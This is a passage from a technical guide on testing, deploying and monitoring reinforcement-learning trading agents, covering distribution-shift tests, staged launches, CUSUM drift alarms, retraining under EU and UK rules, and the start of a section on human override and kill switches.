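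Resampling 412 days of returns into ten thousand histories adds no new information. The resampled histories cannot include a crisis that the record missed or a market in which buyers disappear. Resampling also doesn't correct for selection. If the developer chose the agent because its drawdown was small, its returns are probably luckier than average, and every resampled history will reflect that luck. Crisis scenarios and adversarial tests are needed to show the losses missing from the record.

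### What a reviewer should demand

Even a carefully run backtest rarely proves skill. An agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years of test data before its expected result is two standard errors above zero. A reviewer can still reject the weakest evidence by asking for the following:

- A log of every training run and every version tested, including the failures, with daily returns. The training software should write the log automatically, because developers forget abandoned attempts.
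- Results for at least five seeds, including the worst, and a rule fixed before the test for which policy will trade.
- Costs broken down into fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, and market impact at the planned account size. The developer should repeat the test at double the costs.
- Simple baselines that pay the same costs, including a constant position scaled to the agent's volatility.
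- Results with the limits switched on and off, using the same seeds and data, and a count of how often each limit intervened.

Comparing the backtest with and without the loss limits shows whether the agent or the surrounding code kept losses small. If the maximum drawdown is 12% with the limits and 40% without them, the owner is relying on the limits and should watch closely for overnight gaps. If it is 12% either way because no limit triggered, the backtest provides no evidence that the limits work.

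## Testing the agent in markets it was not trained on

Tests on past data show how an agent performs in past markets, and the next market may differ in several ways. An agent can cope with one kind of change, or distribution shift, and fail under another. As *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a test establishes robustness only to the kinds of shift it includes. The owner therefore has to decide which changes matter before choosing a test.

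### Four kinds of shift

Volatility can rise. Correlations can also rise, so positions that used to offset each other fall together. Trading can become slower or more expensive. Other traders can copy the agent or learn to anticipate it, which removes its profit.

The Brownian formula used earlier to set the drawdown limit gives a rough estimate of each change's effect. The table shows the results for the $10 million account if the agent doesn't react to the change.

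| Shift | Expected return | Volatility | Average time to the 15% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 8 years |
| Volatility doubles | 10% | 20% | 9 months |
| Correlations rise from 0.2 to 0.6 | 10% | 15% | 1.6 years |
| Trading costs double, at 77 times turnover a year | 2.3% | 10% | 2.9 years |
| Other traders remove the profit | 0% | 10% | 2.25 years |

The correlation row assumes ten equal positions. Their combined variance is (1 + 9ρ) / 10 times that of a single position, where ρ is the correlation between any two. The higher correlation makes the account 50% more volatile, even though no single position has become riskier.

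A real agent reacts, sensibly or not, so this arithmetic cannot replace a test. *FineFT* (2025), a paper on futures trading, shows that the inputs of a Bitcoin agent jumped suddenly one October. The inputs were technical indicators and included no economic news, so the agent would have had to act in market states it had never encountered.

Some market changes that hurt an agent barely show in ordinary statistics. *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (2026) studies market-making agents, which continuously offer both to buy and to sell. The agents trained in a simulator where buying or selling pressure lasted for about 60 orders at a time. When the same pressure lasted longer, one algorithm earned less and eventually lost money. Another stayed profitable on average, but its worst results became worse.

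### Walk-forward tests and held-out crises

In a walk-forward test, the developer trains an agent on past data, tests it on the next period, then moves both periods forward and repeats. Zernikov's *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) applies this test to RL agents that hedge S&P 500 call options by selling the index short, with test years from 2015 to 2023. For the test year 2020, for example, the agent trained on data up to 2018, and Zernikov used 2019 to choose which version to test.

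The agents usually learned to short less of the index than the textbook hedge requires. When the index falls, expected volatility usually rises, which supports the price of the call, so a full hedge is too large. The smaller hedge reduced downside risk in most years. In 2022 it lost more on bad days, and in 2023 it increased the variance of the results because the correlation the agents had learned between the index and volatility was unusually weak.

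Zernikov also replaced the networks with short formulas that a person can read. The formulas kept much of the benefit but failed in the same difficult years, so being able to read a policy doesn't make it robust.

A walk-forward test covers only the market changes that happened in its test years. It also assumes yearly retraining, so it is weak evidence of how a policy would perform if the owner left it unchanged for three years. Zernikov set trading costs to zero, so his test could not measure the effect of a change in costs, and he had only 75 test episodes for 2015, compared with 759 for 2022. Rerunning the test after each design change also overfits the design to the test years.

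A harsher test is to remove a crash and everything after it from the training data, then run the finished agent through that crash. *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) compares RL market makers in a calm 2019 sample and a 2020 sample that includes the start of the COVID-19 crisis. On Apple shares in 2020, an ordinary RL policy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.87, and two versions trained for robustness had 4.55 and 5.52. The large gains came in heavily traded shares, where the agent could find someone to trade with even in the crisis.

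Holding out a single crisis tests the agent on only one path of prices, and developers already know how that crisis went. Holding out several different kinds of crisis is better. In 2008 the market fell for months, in 2020 it fell within weeks, and in 2022 shares and bonds fell together.

### Training in one market and testing in another

Developers can also train an agent in one simulator and test it in another, or on real prices. A collapse in performance suggests that the agent learned the quirks of its simulator. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually careful version of this test in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*.

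Their agent hedges a changing portfolio of clients' S&P 500 options for 40 days at a time. Each day it observes the index level and the portfolio's delta, which is the amount its value changes when the index moves by one point, and chooses how much of that exposure to offset. Delta hedging, the standard method, offsets all of it. Training used data from 1996 to 2017 and minimised the average loss in the worst 5% of results (the CVaR). The test covered January 2018 to August 2023.

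Over the whole test, the agent's tail loss was 3.1% smaller than that of delta hedging. The result depended heavily on the market.

| Market during the 40 days | Tail loss, delta hedging | Tail loss, RL agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatile and falling | 201.9 | 184.0 | −8.9% |
| Calm and falling | 67.6 | 64.6 | −4.4% |
| Calm and rising | 50.9 | 54.7 | +7.4% |
| Volatile and rising | 122.5 | 134.6 | +9.9% |
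| All | 80.2 | 77.7 | −3.1% |

The agent had learned to keep a position that gains when the index falls. This position works like insurance, and it cost an average of 0.65 per episode. The best of six simple hedging rules, tuned on the same training data, achieved about half of the improvement. An owner could not use the table to decide when to run the agent, because the table sorts the episodes by what the market did afterwards.

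Chen and colleagues then trained the same kind of agent in four other markets and tested each version on the same real data. (The 3.3% in the first row comes from three of the five training runs behind the 3.1% above.)

| Training market | Tail loss compared with delta hedging |
|---|---|
| Real index prices and real option prices | 3.3% lower |
| Real index prices, option values from a formula | 1.9% lower |
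| Simulator with changing volatility | 1.1% lower |
| Simulator with constant volatility | 1.0% higher |
| The same simulator, set to the volatility of the test period | No difference |

In the last row, the simulator used a volatility that nobody could have known in advance, and the agent still only matched delta hedging. Correcting the volatility still left the simple simulator without crashes, runs of volatile days, or the tendency of volatility to rise when the index falls. The weak point of testing across simulators is that two simulators can share the same omission, and an agent that relies on it will pass in both.

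The evidence that the RL agent beats delta hedging is weak. All five training runs improved on it, by an average of 2.5 points, but they all used the same period of market history. When Chen and colleagues resampled that history in blocks of 63 trading days, the 95% interval for the improvement ran from −2.1 to 8.1 points, which includes zero. The result was more robust to changes in trading costs, with the agent keeping an advantage of between 1.9 and 4.6 points at every cost from zero to 0.2%.

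### Searching for the worst nearby market

A tester can search for a bad market instead of waiting for one to occur. The search needs a limit on how far the new market may differ from the training data. Researchers often measure this difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount by which the outcomes in one data set must be moved to turn it into another.

For example, suppose one market has daily returns of −1, 0, 1 and 2%, and another has −3, 0, 1 and 2%. One outcome in four has to move by 2 percentage points, so the distance is 0.5 points. A common variant squares each move, averages the squares and takes the square root. This gives 1 point here, because squaring puts more weight on large moves. When the outcomes are whole price paths, the size of a move can be the largest gap between the old and new paths on any day.

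*Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (He, Sutter and Gonon, 2025) uses this distance to attack hedging agents trained on simulated share-price paths. The paper's program calculates whether a small rise or a small fall in each price on each path would increase the agent's hedging loss, and moves the price in that direction. It repeats this 20 times, making the largest moves on the paths where they increase the loss most, while keeping the overall distance within the limit.

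They also trained agents to resist the attack by adding the loss on the altered paths to the loss on the original paths. The table shows the CVaR of the hedging loss for an ordinary agent and for one trained against attacks of size 0.1, measured in units of the share price. The two rows come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| Size of attack | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
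|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.93 | 1.96 | 2.14 | 2.45 | 4.58 | 8.07 |
| Robust training | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2.11 | 2.25 | 3.12 | 4.32 |

An attack of 0.1 raised the ordinary agent's loss by 27%, and an attack of 0.5 more than quadrupled it. Robust training removed about three fifths of the damage from the largest attack but raised the loss with no attack by about 3%. Attacks smaller than 0.1 hardly changed the correlations between prices on different days, so a risk manager who compares only such summary statistics could miss a market that is bad for this particular agent.

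Robust training helped most when data were scarce. With only 5,000 training paths, it cut the average loss on unattacked test paths from 6.21 to 2.86. With 100,000 paths, robust and ordinary training both gave about 1.95. The pattern was similar when He and colleagues changed the simulator's parameters by up to 10%. The attack size that worked best in training shrank as the data grew, from 0.5 with 5,000 paths to 0.005 with 100,000. Much of the benefit therefore comes from making up for a small sample, which is still valuable to a firm that trains on real price histories. Robust training takes about ten times as much computing as ordinary training.

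In tests on the real prices of five large US companies from March 2020 to September 2021, robust training lowered the measured risk for every company, by 8% to 42%. But the 300 test windows overlap heavily and cover only about 13 separate 30-day periods. Combining robust training with a wider range of simulated markets gave worse results than ordinary training for four of the five companies. He et al. suggest that the wider range, which they estimated from old data, no longer matched the market.

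The search finds a bad market near the training data, but not necessarily the worst one. Whether "near" includes a crash depends on the formula for distance. Adding a one-in-a-thousand chance of a 30-point fall moves the data 0.03 points under the simple version of the distance and 0.95 points under the squared version. Even when such a crash is within the limit, a program that makes small changes to existing paths may not find it. The search also assumes that other traders do not react to the agent.

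### Markets that keep drifting

Robust training of this kind treats all past data as equally relevant, even if the market has been changing steadily. *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (Schneider, Looser and colleagues, October 2026) extends the method to handle such drift. It gives recent paths more weight, and its attack can make harmful paths more likely as well as shifting the paths themselves.

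Giving recent data more weight makes the agent's training data more relevant but reduces the effective amount of it. Suppose the data consist of five yearly blocks, aged 1 to 5 years. With equal weights, their average age is 3 years. Weights of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0%, from newest to oldest, reduce that to 2 years. But the effective number of blocks, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, falls from 5 to 3.3.

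Schneider and colleagues tested the method in a simulated market whose average growth and long-run volatility changed by equal steps over eight blocks. They trained on the first five blocks, used the sixth to choose the settings and tested on the last two. The table gives the results for the final block, the furthest from the training data.

| Training method | CVaR of hedging loss | Change |
|---|---|---|
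| Ordinary | 8.99 | – |
| More weight on recent paths | 8.71 | −3.2% |
| Attack makes harmful paths more likely | 8.13 | −9.6% |
| Attack moves the paths | 7.81 | −13.1% |
| Attack does both | 7.27 | −19.2% |
| Attack does both, with more weight on recent paths | 7.22 | −19.7% |

The combined attack accounts for almost all of the gain, and the benefit from weighting recent paths is smaller than the variation between random seeds. Robust training slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. The best agent's CVaR was 21% higher in the final block than in the sixth, compared with 31% for ordinary training.

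A steady drift is also the easiest case for a method that gives more weight to recent data. If the next market is more like 2008 than like last year, the agent needs the older data, which the method gave less weight.

The results were more mixed when Schneider and colleagues used simulators fitted to the real prices of five US companies. They trained agents on prices simulated from 2008–2019 data and tested them on prices simulated from 2024–2025 data. The combined attack lowered risk in six of ten comparisons and made no difference in three. The test period was milder than the training period, so the experiment did not test the agents in an unfamiliar crisis.

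### News signals in the 2025 tariff shock

An agent can also fail because one of its inputs loses its meaning. Yang (2026), in *When Valid Signals Fail*, had a language model score each day's news and company filings for sentiment, importance, novelty and contradiction. A separate policy, trained with RL on 2023–2024 data, used these scores to make all the trading decisions for 20 large US shares and an S&P 500 fund.

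Yang tested four versions of the policy, with five seeds each, on both halves of 2025. New US tariffs made the market volatile in the first half, and the second half was calmer.

| Inputs added to prices | Sharpe ratio, first half | Maximum drawdown, first half | Sharpe ratio, second half | Maximum drawdown, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 34.9% | 0.81 | 15.0% |
| News scores | −0.41 | 42.1% | 1.00 | 16.3% |
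| Economic data | −0.01 | 34.8% | 1.10 | 15.3% |
| Both | −0.27 | 38.7% | 1.04 | 17.3% |

Yang concludes that the scores were valid but stopped helping the policy once the market changed. The averages are consistent with this, but none of the differences from the price-only version is statistically significant.

The evidence that the scores were valid is also weaker than the title suggests. Yang chose the language model's instructions because they predicted returns in January 2025, but by the same measure they failed in February. Yang also reports correlations above 0.15 between the scores and later returns, but those figures match the average correlation divided by its day-to-day variation. The average correlation itself was at most 0.04. A signal that weak could easily have failed without any change in the market.

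For an owner with a 15% drawdown limit, the more important result is that every version's average drawdown was more than 30%. The economic data included the VIX, which should have signalled danger to the policy, but the drawdown was the same without it. One possible reason is that the VIX closed above 50 in April 2025 but never rose above 38.6 in the training data.

### Whether regime detectors help

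If one policy cannot handle every market, a developer can train several and switch between them. The switch depends on a regime detector, a program that classifies the current market as, for example, calm, volatile or falling. Asadi and Safabakhsh (2026), in *Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching*, describe how a slow detector keeps the wrong policy running after the market has changed, while a fast one switches policies unnecessarily.

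Suppose a detector raises an alarm when volatility over the last 20 days is 50% above normal. If volatility suddenly doubles, the alarm comes after about nine days. Over those nine days, a typical (one standard deviation) move in the $10 million account is about $380,000, twice the normal amount. A five-day window shortens the delay to about three days, but even if returns are normally distributed, it raises a false alarm on about 5% of ordinary days, compared with 0.1% for the 20-day window.

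In *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, Fernández Vicente (2025) measured how much a perfect detector would help. His simulated market switched repeatedly between zero, one, five and seven competing RL market makers, and he had trained one policy for each case.

| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| One policy, trained against seven competitors | 1,531 |
| One policy, trained without competitors | 3,240 |
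| The same policy, retrained continually at a high learning rate | 1,923 |
| The same policy, retrained continually at a lower learning rate | 3,432 |
| Four policies, taking turns of random length | 4,170 |
| Four policies, with more time for those that do well in regular trials | 4,747 |
| Four policies, always the right one | 5,254 |

The policy trained in the toughest market did worst overall, so harsh training conditions don't guarantee robustness. Fast retraining was worse than no retraining because the network forgot what it had learned before. Letting the policies take turns at random, with no detection, earned 79% of the reward of a perfect detector, so much of the benefit came from having several policies. Regular trials raised the figure to 90%, but with real money, every trial lets some unsuitable policies trade.

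Fernández Vicente tested only markets for which one of the policies had been trained. These are easier than new markets or markets where other traders study the agent and learn to exploit it. According to Asadi and Safabakhsh, a learned switch between policies becomes unreliable in a market unlike any in the training data, and often selects an unsuitable policy. Their alternative finds the most similar past periods and uses the policy that did best in them. On shares, its total return was 34%, compared with 26% for the best single policy. But the search always returns the closest past periods, even if none of them resembles the current market.

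A single policy can also learn to adapt by itself, but it too adapts with a delay. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) tested hedging policies that had adapted to the volatility of one market and then had to trade in another. Policies trained on many volatility levels, each fixed for a whole episode, did much worse after the switch than when they started fresh. Letting volatility change at random during training episodes, with a small probability such as 0.01, greatly reduced the risk after a switch and barely worsened performance otherwise, provided the changes were not too frequent.

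No detector tested so far justifies looser loss limits. The owner should keep positions small enough that the account can survive losses in the days before an alarm, without counting on earlier detection.

### A test table for the $10 million account

An owner can combine the results of these tests in one table. Suppose the account's positions are small enough to meet the $200,000 tail-loss budget, and a safety layer cuts them further as the drawdown approaches 15%. For each shift, the developer runs the agent and its limits through 1,000 artificial one-year histories. The figures below are invented to show how to read the table.

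| Shift | Drawdown exceeded in one history in ten | 99% CVaR, daily | Histories that breach the 15% limit | Orders altered by the safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% | $195,000 | 0 | 4% |
| Volatility doubles | 14.1% | $330,000 | 6 | 37% |
| Correlations rise from 0.2 to 0.6 | 12.9% | $270,000 | 2 | 24% |
| Costs double and sales take three days | 13.8% | $210,000 | 31 | 15% |
| Other traders remove the profit | 12.4% | $185,000 | 0 | 19% |
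| Worst market found by search | 15.8% | $360,000 | 140 | 46% |
| 2020 crash, held out of training | 14.2% (one path) | Too few days | 0 of 1 | 52% |

The owner should set the criteria for passing before seeing any results. Here, the agent might pass if its CVaR is no more than $300,000 under any shift, there are no more than 10 breaches per 1,000 histories, and no more than 25% of its orders are altered.

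When volatility doubles, the drawdown limit almost always holds, but the CVaR is too high. The safety layer in this example reacts to losses rather than volatility, so positions stay large until the account has fallen. Dividing position sizes by recent volatility would help, though only after the delay described above. The layer also alters more than a third of the orders, so the developer should check that the policy was trained with the layer on.

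The row for slow sales has more breaches than any other row except the search, even though its CVaR is close to normal and the layer alters few orders. The layer is designed on the assumption that it can sell immediately. It can't in this market, so selling needs to start at a smaller drawdown.

The agent still passes every mark when other traders eliminate its profit. The table needs a column for return after costs to show that the profit is gone.

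The search result depends on the distance the owner allows. One reasonable choice is the largest Wasserstein distance between any two consecutive years in the training data, which limits the search to changes no larger than those the market has already produced. An agent that fails within that limit may still be usable with smaller positions.

After zero breaches in 1,000 histories, the true breach rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and that figure holds only if the simulated market is realistic. After any fix, the developer should run every row again, because a change that helps in one market can hurt in another. For example, selling earlier would reduce breaches when sales are slow but would also make the layer alter even more orders when volatility doubles.

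## Going live in stages and noticing when the market has changed

An agent that has passed all its tests has still never sent a real order. Its owner can limit losses from surprises by giving it more money only as evidence builds up that it works in live trading. Even once the agent is trading the full amount, the owner has to keep checking that the market still resembles the one in the tests.

### Four stages

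The table gives one possible schedule for the $10 million account, with illustrative figures. The owner should set the final figures before the first stage, because a team that has waited a year to launch will be tempted to accept results that fall just short.

| Stage | Enter when | Move on when | Step back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow trading, with no orders sent | The agent has passed its tests with its limits switched on | The backtest program reproduces every proposed order for 60 trading days | Any order differs without explanation |
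| Pilot, with $100,000 and orders of up to $5,000 | The kill switch works on the live connection | 500 orders have gone through, and the firm's records match the broker's every day | A position appears that the agent's records don't explain |
| Capped capital of $1 million | Pilot results have corrected the cost forecast | Costs stay within a quarter of the forecast for three months, with no unresolved alarm | Drawdown reaches 10%, or the safety layer alters twice as many orders as in tests |
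| Increases to $2, $4, $7 and $10 million | Someone has recorded a cost forecast for the next size | Costs match that forecast for a month at each size | Costs exceed the forecast, or an alarm has no harmless explanation |

In shadow trading, the agent proposes orders from live data, and the gateway records them without sending them. This exposes faults that don't show up in a backtest, such as prices that arrive late or an indicator that the live code calculates differently from the training code. Each night, the developer can run the recorded data through the backtest program. A policy with fixed weights and a fixed random seed should propose exactly the same orders as it did live, so any difference points to a fault. Shadow trading can't show whether anyone would have traded at the recorded prices.

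Pilot orders show whether the agent handles partly filled orders correctly, whether cancellations arrive in time and what the broker actually charges. But a $5,000 order is too small to move the price of a large company's shares, so it can't show how larger orders would affect the price.

Market impact starts to show at $1 million. Under the square-root formula used earlier to correct backtests, a $200,000 order in the share from that example costs 0.06%, compared with 0.2% for the $2 million order that the full account might send. Each doubling of the account should therefore raise the impact cost per dollar by about 41%. If the cost rises much faster than that, the agent is already trading as much as its market can absorb, and the owner should stop adding money.

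None of these stages is likely to include a crash. If crashes come every ten years on average, a year-long launch has about a 10% chance of including one. The crisis tests before launch therefore remain the main evidence of how the agent would behave in a crash.

Phased launches are already normal practice. In its 2025 review of ten trading firms, the FCA found that firms introduced algorithms slowly and with significant scrutiny, and it describes small, closely watched pilot trades as good practice. Many firms gave an established algorithm the same review as a new one before using it in another market. But some had no formal written procedure for deployment, and responsibility for key parts of the process was often unclear.

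The FCA found more variation in simulation testing. Firms invented stressful scenarios, replayed historical ones, or did both. The better firms quickly added each new market shock to their test data, while the weaker ones covered too few scenarios. Firms that used third-party algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations, which are a poor basis for approving an agent whose policy nobody can read. EU rules add a capacity test. According to ESMA, a firm's systems should be able to process twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

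### Why profit is a slow alarm

Suppose the owner wants to know whether the agent's true Sharpe ratio is 1 or 0. A one-sided 5% test wrongly credits a worthless agent with skill one time in 20, and 80% power means that it recognises a skilled agent four times in five. The time required is

years = ((1.645 + 0.842) / 1)² = 6.2

The two numbers in the inner brackets are the normal-distribution values for 5% and 80%, and the divisor is the difference between the Sharpe ratios. The owner would need almost 25 years of data to distinguish a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 from 0.

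A profitable quarter is weak evidence that an agent has an edge. An agent with a Sharpe ratio of 1 makes money in 69% of three-month periods, and an agent with no edge does so in 50%. If the owner initially thinks the two are equally likely, a profitable quarter raises the probability of an edge only to 58%.

The same test can detect excess trading costs much sooner. Suppose the cost of a single order has a standard deviation of 30 basis points, and the agent sends 50 orders a day. The test then needs about 220 orders, less than a week of trading, to detect costs 5 basis points above forecast. It may take somewhat longer in practice, because orders on the same day share market conditions.

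### Signals that change sooner

The simplest check on the agent's inputs is to count how many fall outside their range in the training data. In Yang's 2025 test, this check would have raised a warning as soon as the VIX passed its training high. A range check misses unusual combinations of individually normal values, such as a share index and the VIX rising together.

An autoencoder, a network that compresses its inputs and then tries to reconstruct them, can catch some of these combinations because it reconstructs inputs poorly when they are unlike its training data. *FineFT* uses a version of this method to control a Bitcoin agent. When recent inputs look unfamiliar, the program switches to a rule that opens no new positions and closes the current one if its drawdown exceeds 5%. In the backtest, this rule was active most of the time, and its share grew as the test moved further from the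 training data. An owner who sees that trend in live trading should retrain the agent or check whether the detector is too strict.

Li, Fu and colleagues (*Trading Confidence*, 2026) gave an RL agent the reconstruction error and two other measures of uncertainty as inputs. Across backtests in four US recessions, its average return was 21.7%, compared with 3.2% for a standard RL agent. This suggests such signals can help an agent trade, but the comparison doesn't measure how early they would warn a person.

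The mix of actions may also shift before losses appear. If an agent normally buys in 30% of its decisions, holds in 50% and sells in 20%, a week in which it buys in 55%, holds in 30% and sells in 15% is worth investigating. In a constructed demonstration, *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) compares a monitor of the whole mix with one that counts only prohibited actions. The whole-mix monitor detected the drift earlier at a similar false-alarm rate, but it had an advantage because the simulated drift always began among the permitted actions.

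Another signal is disagreement among copies of the agent trained with different seeds. Suppose five copies normally propose holdings between 38% and 45% of the account. If one day they propose 80%, 60%, 45%, 10% and −20%, the market is probably unlike the training data. *UNIQ* (2026) cites evidence that such disagreement is low on familiar inputs and high on unfamiliar ones, but warns that its scale varies from task to task, so the owner has to measure the normal level during shadow trading. Agreement is weaker evidence of safety, because copies trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

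Interventions by the safety layer are the easiest signal to collect. If the layer altered 4% of orders in tests, the owner should expect about two alterations on a day with 50 orders. Eight or more would occur by chance on fewer than one such day in 1,000 if the alterations were independent. But alterations tend to cluster, so a careful owner would set the threshold from the shadow-trading record.

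The developer can check whether the market or the agent has changed by saving several thousand market situations and running the live policy on them every night. If a frozen policy's actions in the saved situations stay the same while its live actions change, the cause is the market or the data feed. If its actions in the saved situations change, someone has altered the policy or its software.

Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, simulate a trading rule that suddenly becomes six times as sensitive to costs while staying within its position limit. They point out that this change need not reduce profit. A monitor that replayed the rule with altered costs raised an alarm after 7 periods, while one that only watched costs and trades took 55. Over many repetitions, the second monitor was roughly three times slower. The simulated rule was a short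 formula, so a neural network with hundreds of inputs may be harder to monitor.

An unfamiliar market may be harmless. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) therefore tests whether a model's average loss has risen by more than an acceptable amount, while capping the chance of a false alarm. For a trading agent, the error in its cost forecasts is a better measure of loss than profit, because it is much less noisy. An alarm based on inputs alone can justify smaller positions while someone investigates.

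### A cumulative-sum alarm

Small changes are hard to spot one day at a time. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) alarm adds them up:

total today = max(0, total yesterday + today's value − target − slack)

The slack keeps ordinary fluctuations from adding up. The program raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. In the version that *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) describes, it then resets the total to zero.

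Suppose the forecast trading cost is 10 basis points, and the daily average varies around it with a standard deviation of 4. To detect a rise of 4 basis points, the owner sets the slack at 2, half the rise, and the threshold at 16.

| Day | Cost | Cost − 10 − 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 11 | −1 | 5 |
| 6 | 17 | 5 | 10 |
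| 7 | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| 8 | 18 | 6 | 18: alarm |

The run of high costs triggers the alarm. The highest single cost, 18, is only two standard deviations above the forecast, and a cost that high occurs by chance about once in 44 days.

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The next table uses a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed daily costs.

| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay, costs up by 4 | Average delay, costs up by 2 |
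|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 119 trading days | 6 days | 17 days |
| 16 | 338 trading days | 8 days | 27 days |
| 20 | 938 trading days | 10 days | 38 days |

The highest threshold is a good choice for detecting the larger change because it makes false alarms eight times rarer than the lowest threshold does and adds only four days of delay. False alarms still add up when the owner monitors several signals. Five independent alarms at this threshold would together produce a false one about every nine months.

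Every detector has to trade faster detection against fewer false alarms. When the normal and changed distributions are known, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any method with the same interval between false alarms, according to *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022). In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the settings that detected changes in RL agents' results sooner also gave many more false alarms. One cautious detector raised almost no alarms but did not reliably detect the change.

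The best detector also depends on the type of change. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detectors, checks on individual inputs catch a sudden jump in an agent's inputs almost perfectly. CUSUM is better suited to the benchmark's gradual drift, which is nearly invisible at first. That drift imitates mechanical wear, but rising trading costs can build up in a similar way.

Applying CUSUM to profit improves little on a drawdown limit, which is already a CUSUM of losses with a target and slack of zero. The 15% limit takes 2.25 years on average to stop an agent with no edge. The best CUSUM with equally rare false alarms would take about 2.2 years, so the delay comes from the noise in profits rather than the choice of alarm.

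Fund investors use CUSUM anyway because their alternatives are worse. Yashchin and his co-authors calculate that investors can use it to tell in 40 months that a manager no longer beats a benchmark, which is often said to take 40 years. Morgan Stanley Investment Management's *When Good Managers Stumble* (2025) describes a current version that adds comparisons with similar managers.

### Frozen, retrained or always learning

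When the market has changed, the owner can keep the policy frozen, retrain it or let it learn continuously. A frozen policy is still the one that passed the tests, but what it learned becomes outdated.

With scheduled retraining, the developer produces a new version every month or year and tests it before it trades. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026), for example, five agents train on five years of data, and the next year is used for validation and the year after that for the backtest. One of the five then becomes the starting point for the next year's group. Under this schedule, the newest training data are a year old when the agent starts trading and two years old when its successor takes over.

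Retraining doesn't reliably improve results. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equity Trading*, trained five RL algorithms on 20 large US shares up to 2018 and tested them on 2019 and 2020, with and without retraining along the way.

| Algorithm | Annual return, trained once | Annual return, retrained | Maximum drawdown, trained once | Maximum drawdown, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
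| A2C | 20.5% | 29.8% | 31.1% | 33.5% |
| PPO | 27.9% | 32.2% | 25.3% | 22.8% |
| SAC | 39.0% | 40.4% | 24.2% | 23.2% |
| TD3 | 42.0% | 41.9% | 25.2% | 28.7% |
| DDPG | 55.5% | 29.8% | 33.5% | 33.5% |

Retraining raised three of the returns and nearly halved one, while every drawdown remained far above 15%. Wang and Zhang suggest that DDPG is hard to tune for every retraining period. The evidence is weak, because they don't report how much results varied between runs and they chose companies that had survived the whole period. Retrained A2C and DDPG also have almost identical returns and drawdowns but different Sharpe ratios, so one of those two sets of results may contain an error.

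With online learning, the weights change while the agent trades. This is the quickest way to adapt, but there is no fixed version to test, and the agent can learn a bad habit from a few lucky trades. Fernández Vicente's market maker, for example, earned less with fast continual retraining than with none. The agent may also try unfamiliar actions with the owner's money in order to learn from them. It is safer to let a copy learn in shadow trading and promote it only after it passes all the tests.

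EU rules also make online learning hard to justify. Firms must retest an algorithm after every material change, which an ESMA briefing defined in February 2026 as any modification that "may alter the behaviour, risk profile, or compliance posture" of the algorithm. Under the briefing, firms should consider retesting after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component, replacing a data feed or changing the kill-switch logic. The briefing is non-binding and does not declare every retraining material. But new weights can usually alter an agent's behaviour, so a firm that skips the tests needs evidence that the behaviour hasn't changed. The definition is also broad enough to cover a new model version or an edited prompt in a language-model agent.

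ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retests whenever the agent's average position on its saved market situations changes by more than 5% of the account, and each monthly update moves that average by 2% of the account in the same direction. If the firm compares each version only with the previous month's, it will never retest, even though the average moves by 24% in a year. It would retest in the third month if it compared each version with the last fully tested one.

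Under EU rules, firms must timestamp, approve and record every material change. The FCA found that some firms go further by requiring a senior manager to approve all changes, or by checking for material changes that staff had misclassified as minor. After retraining, the agent should return to shadow trading, though a shorter period may be enough if its actions in the saved situations have barely changed.

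### What RBC has disclosed about Aiden

RBC's Aiden is the best-known RL agent with a long live record, but almost everything public about that record comes from the bank. In *RBC to Expand AI-Based Trading Platform* (Basar, 2021), RBC executive Shary Mudassir says the bank was still testing Aiden during the extreme volatility of March 2020. He says Aiden maintained strong performance and that this period served as a test before the client launch in October. In the launch release, as reprinted by Markets Media, he adds that Aiden detected the sudden changes and adapted to them.

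Neither account includes slippage figures for those weeks, a comparison of Aiden with RBC's older algorithms, or any record of how often staff intervened. It is also unclear how much of the March trading used real orders. The order of events fits a staged launch, with testing first, then clients in the US and Canada, and Europe later.

RBC says equally little about its controls. Hilton writes that Aiden has discretion "within guardrails" and explores new trading patterns within defined parameters, but does not list them. Finextra's *RBC Capital Markets unveils algo for AI-based e-trading platform* describes the second algorithm, Aiden Arrival, in similar terms. The only concrete restriction is still the one RBC Borealis describes, that the network never writes an order itself.

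RBC has also planned to use the technology in currencies and interest-rate products, according to *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos*. Aiden's record in shares would be weak evidence of how well it would trade in those markets, because they have different trading costs and participants. It is even weaker evidence for how an agent that chooses its own positions would perform, because Aiden's clients decide what to buy and how much.

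## Human override and the kill switch

When an alarm indicates that the agent or the market may have changed, a person has to decide whether the agent keeps trading. Human override consists of four separate powers, which suit different speeds of trading.

| Power | Effect | Who should hold it | When it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve orders | An order waits until a person releases it | A trader | The agent sends a few orders a day, or only its largest orders need approval |
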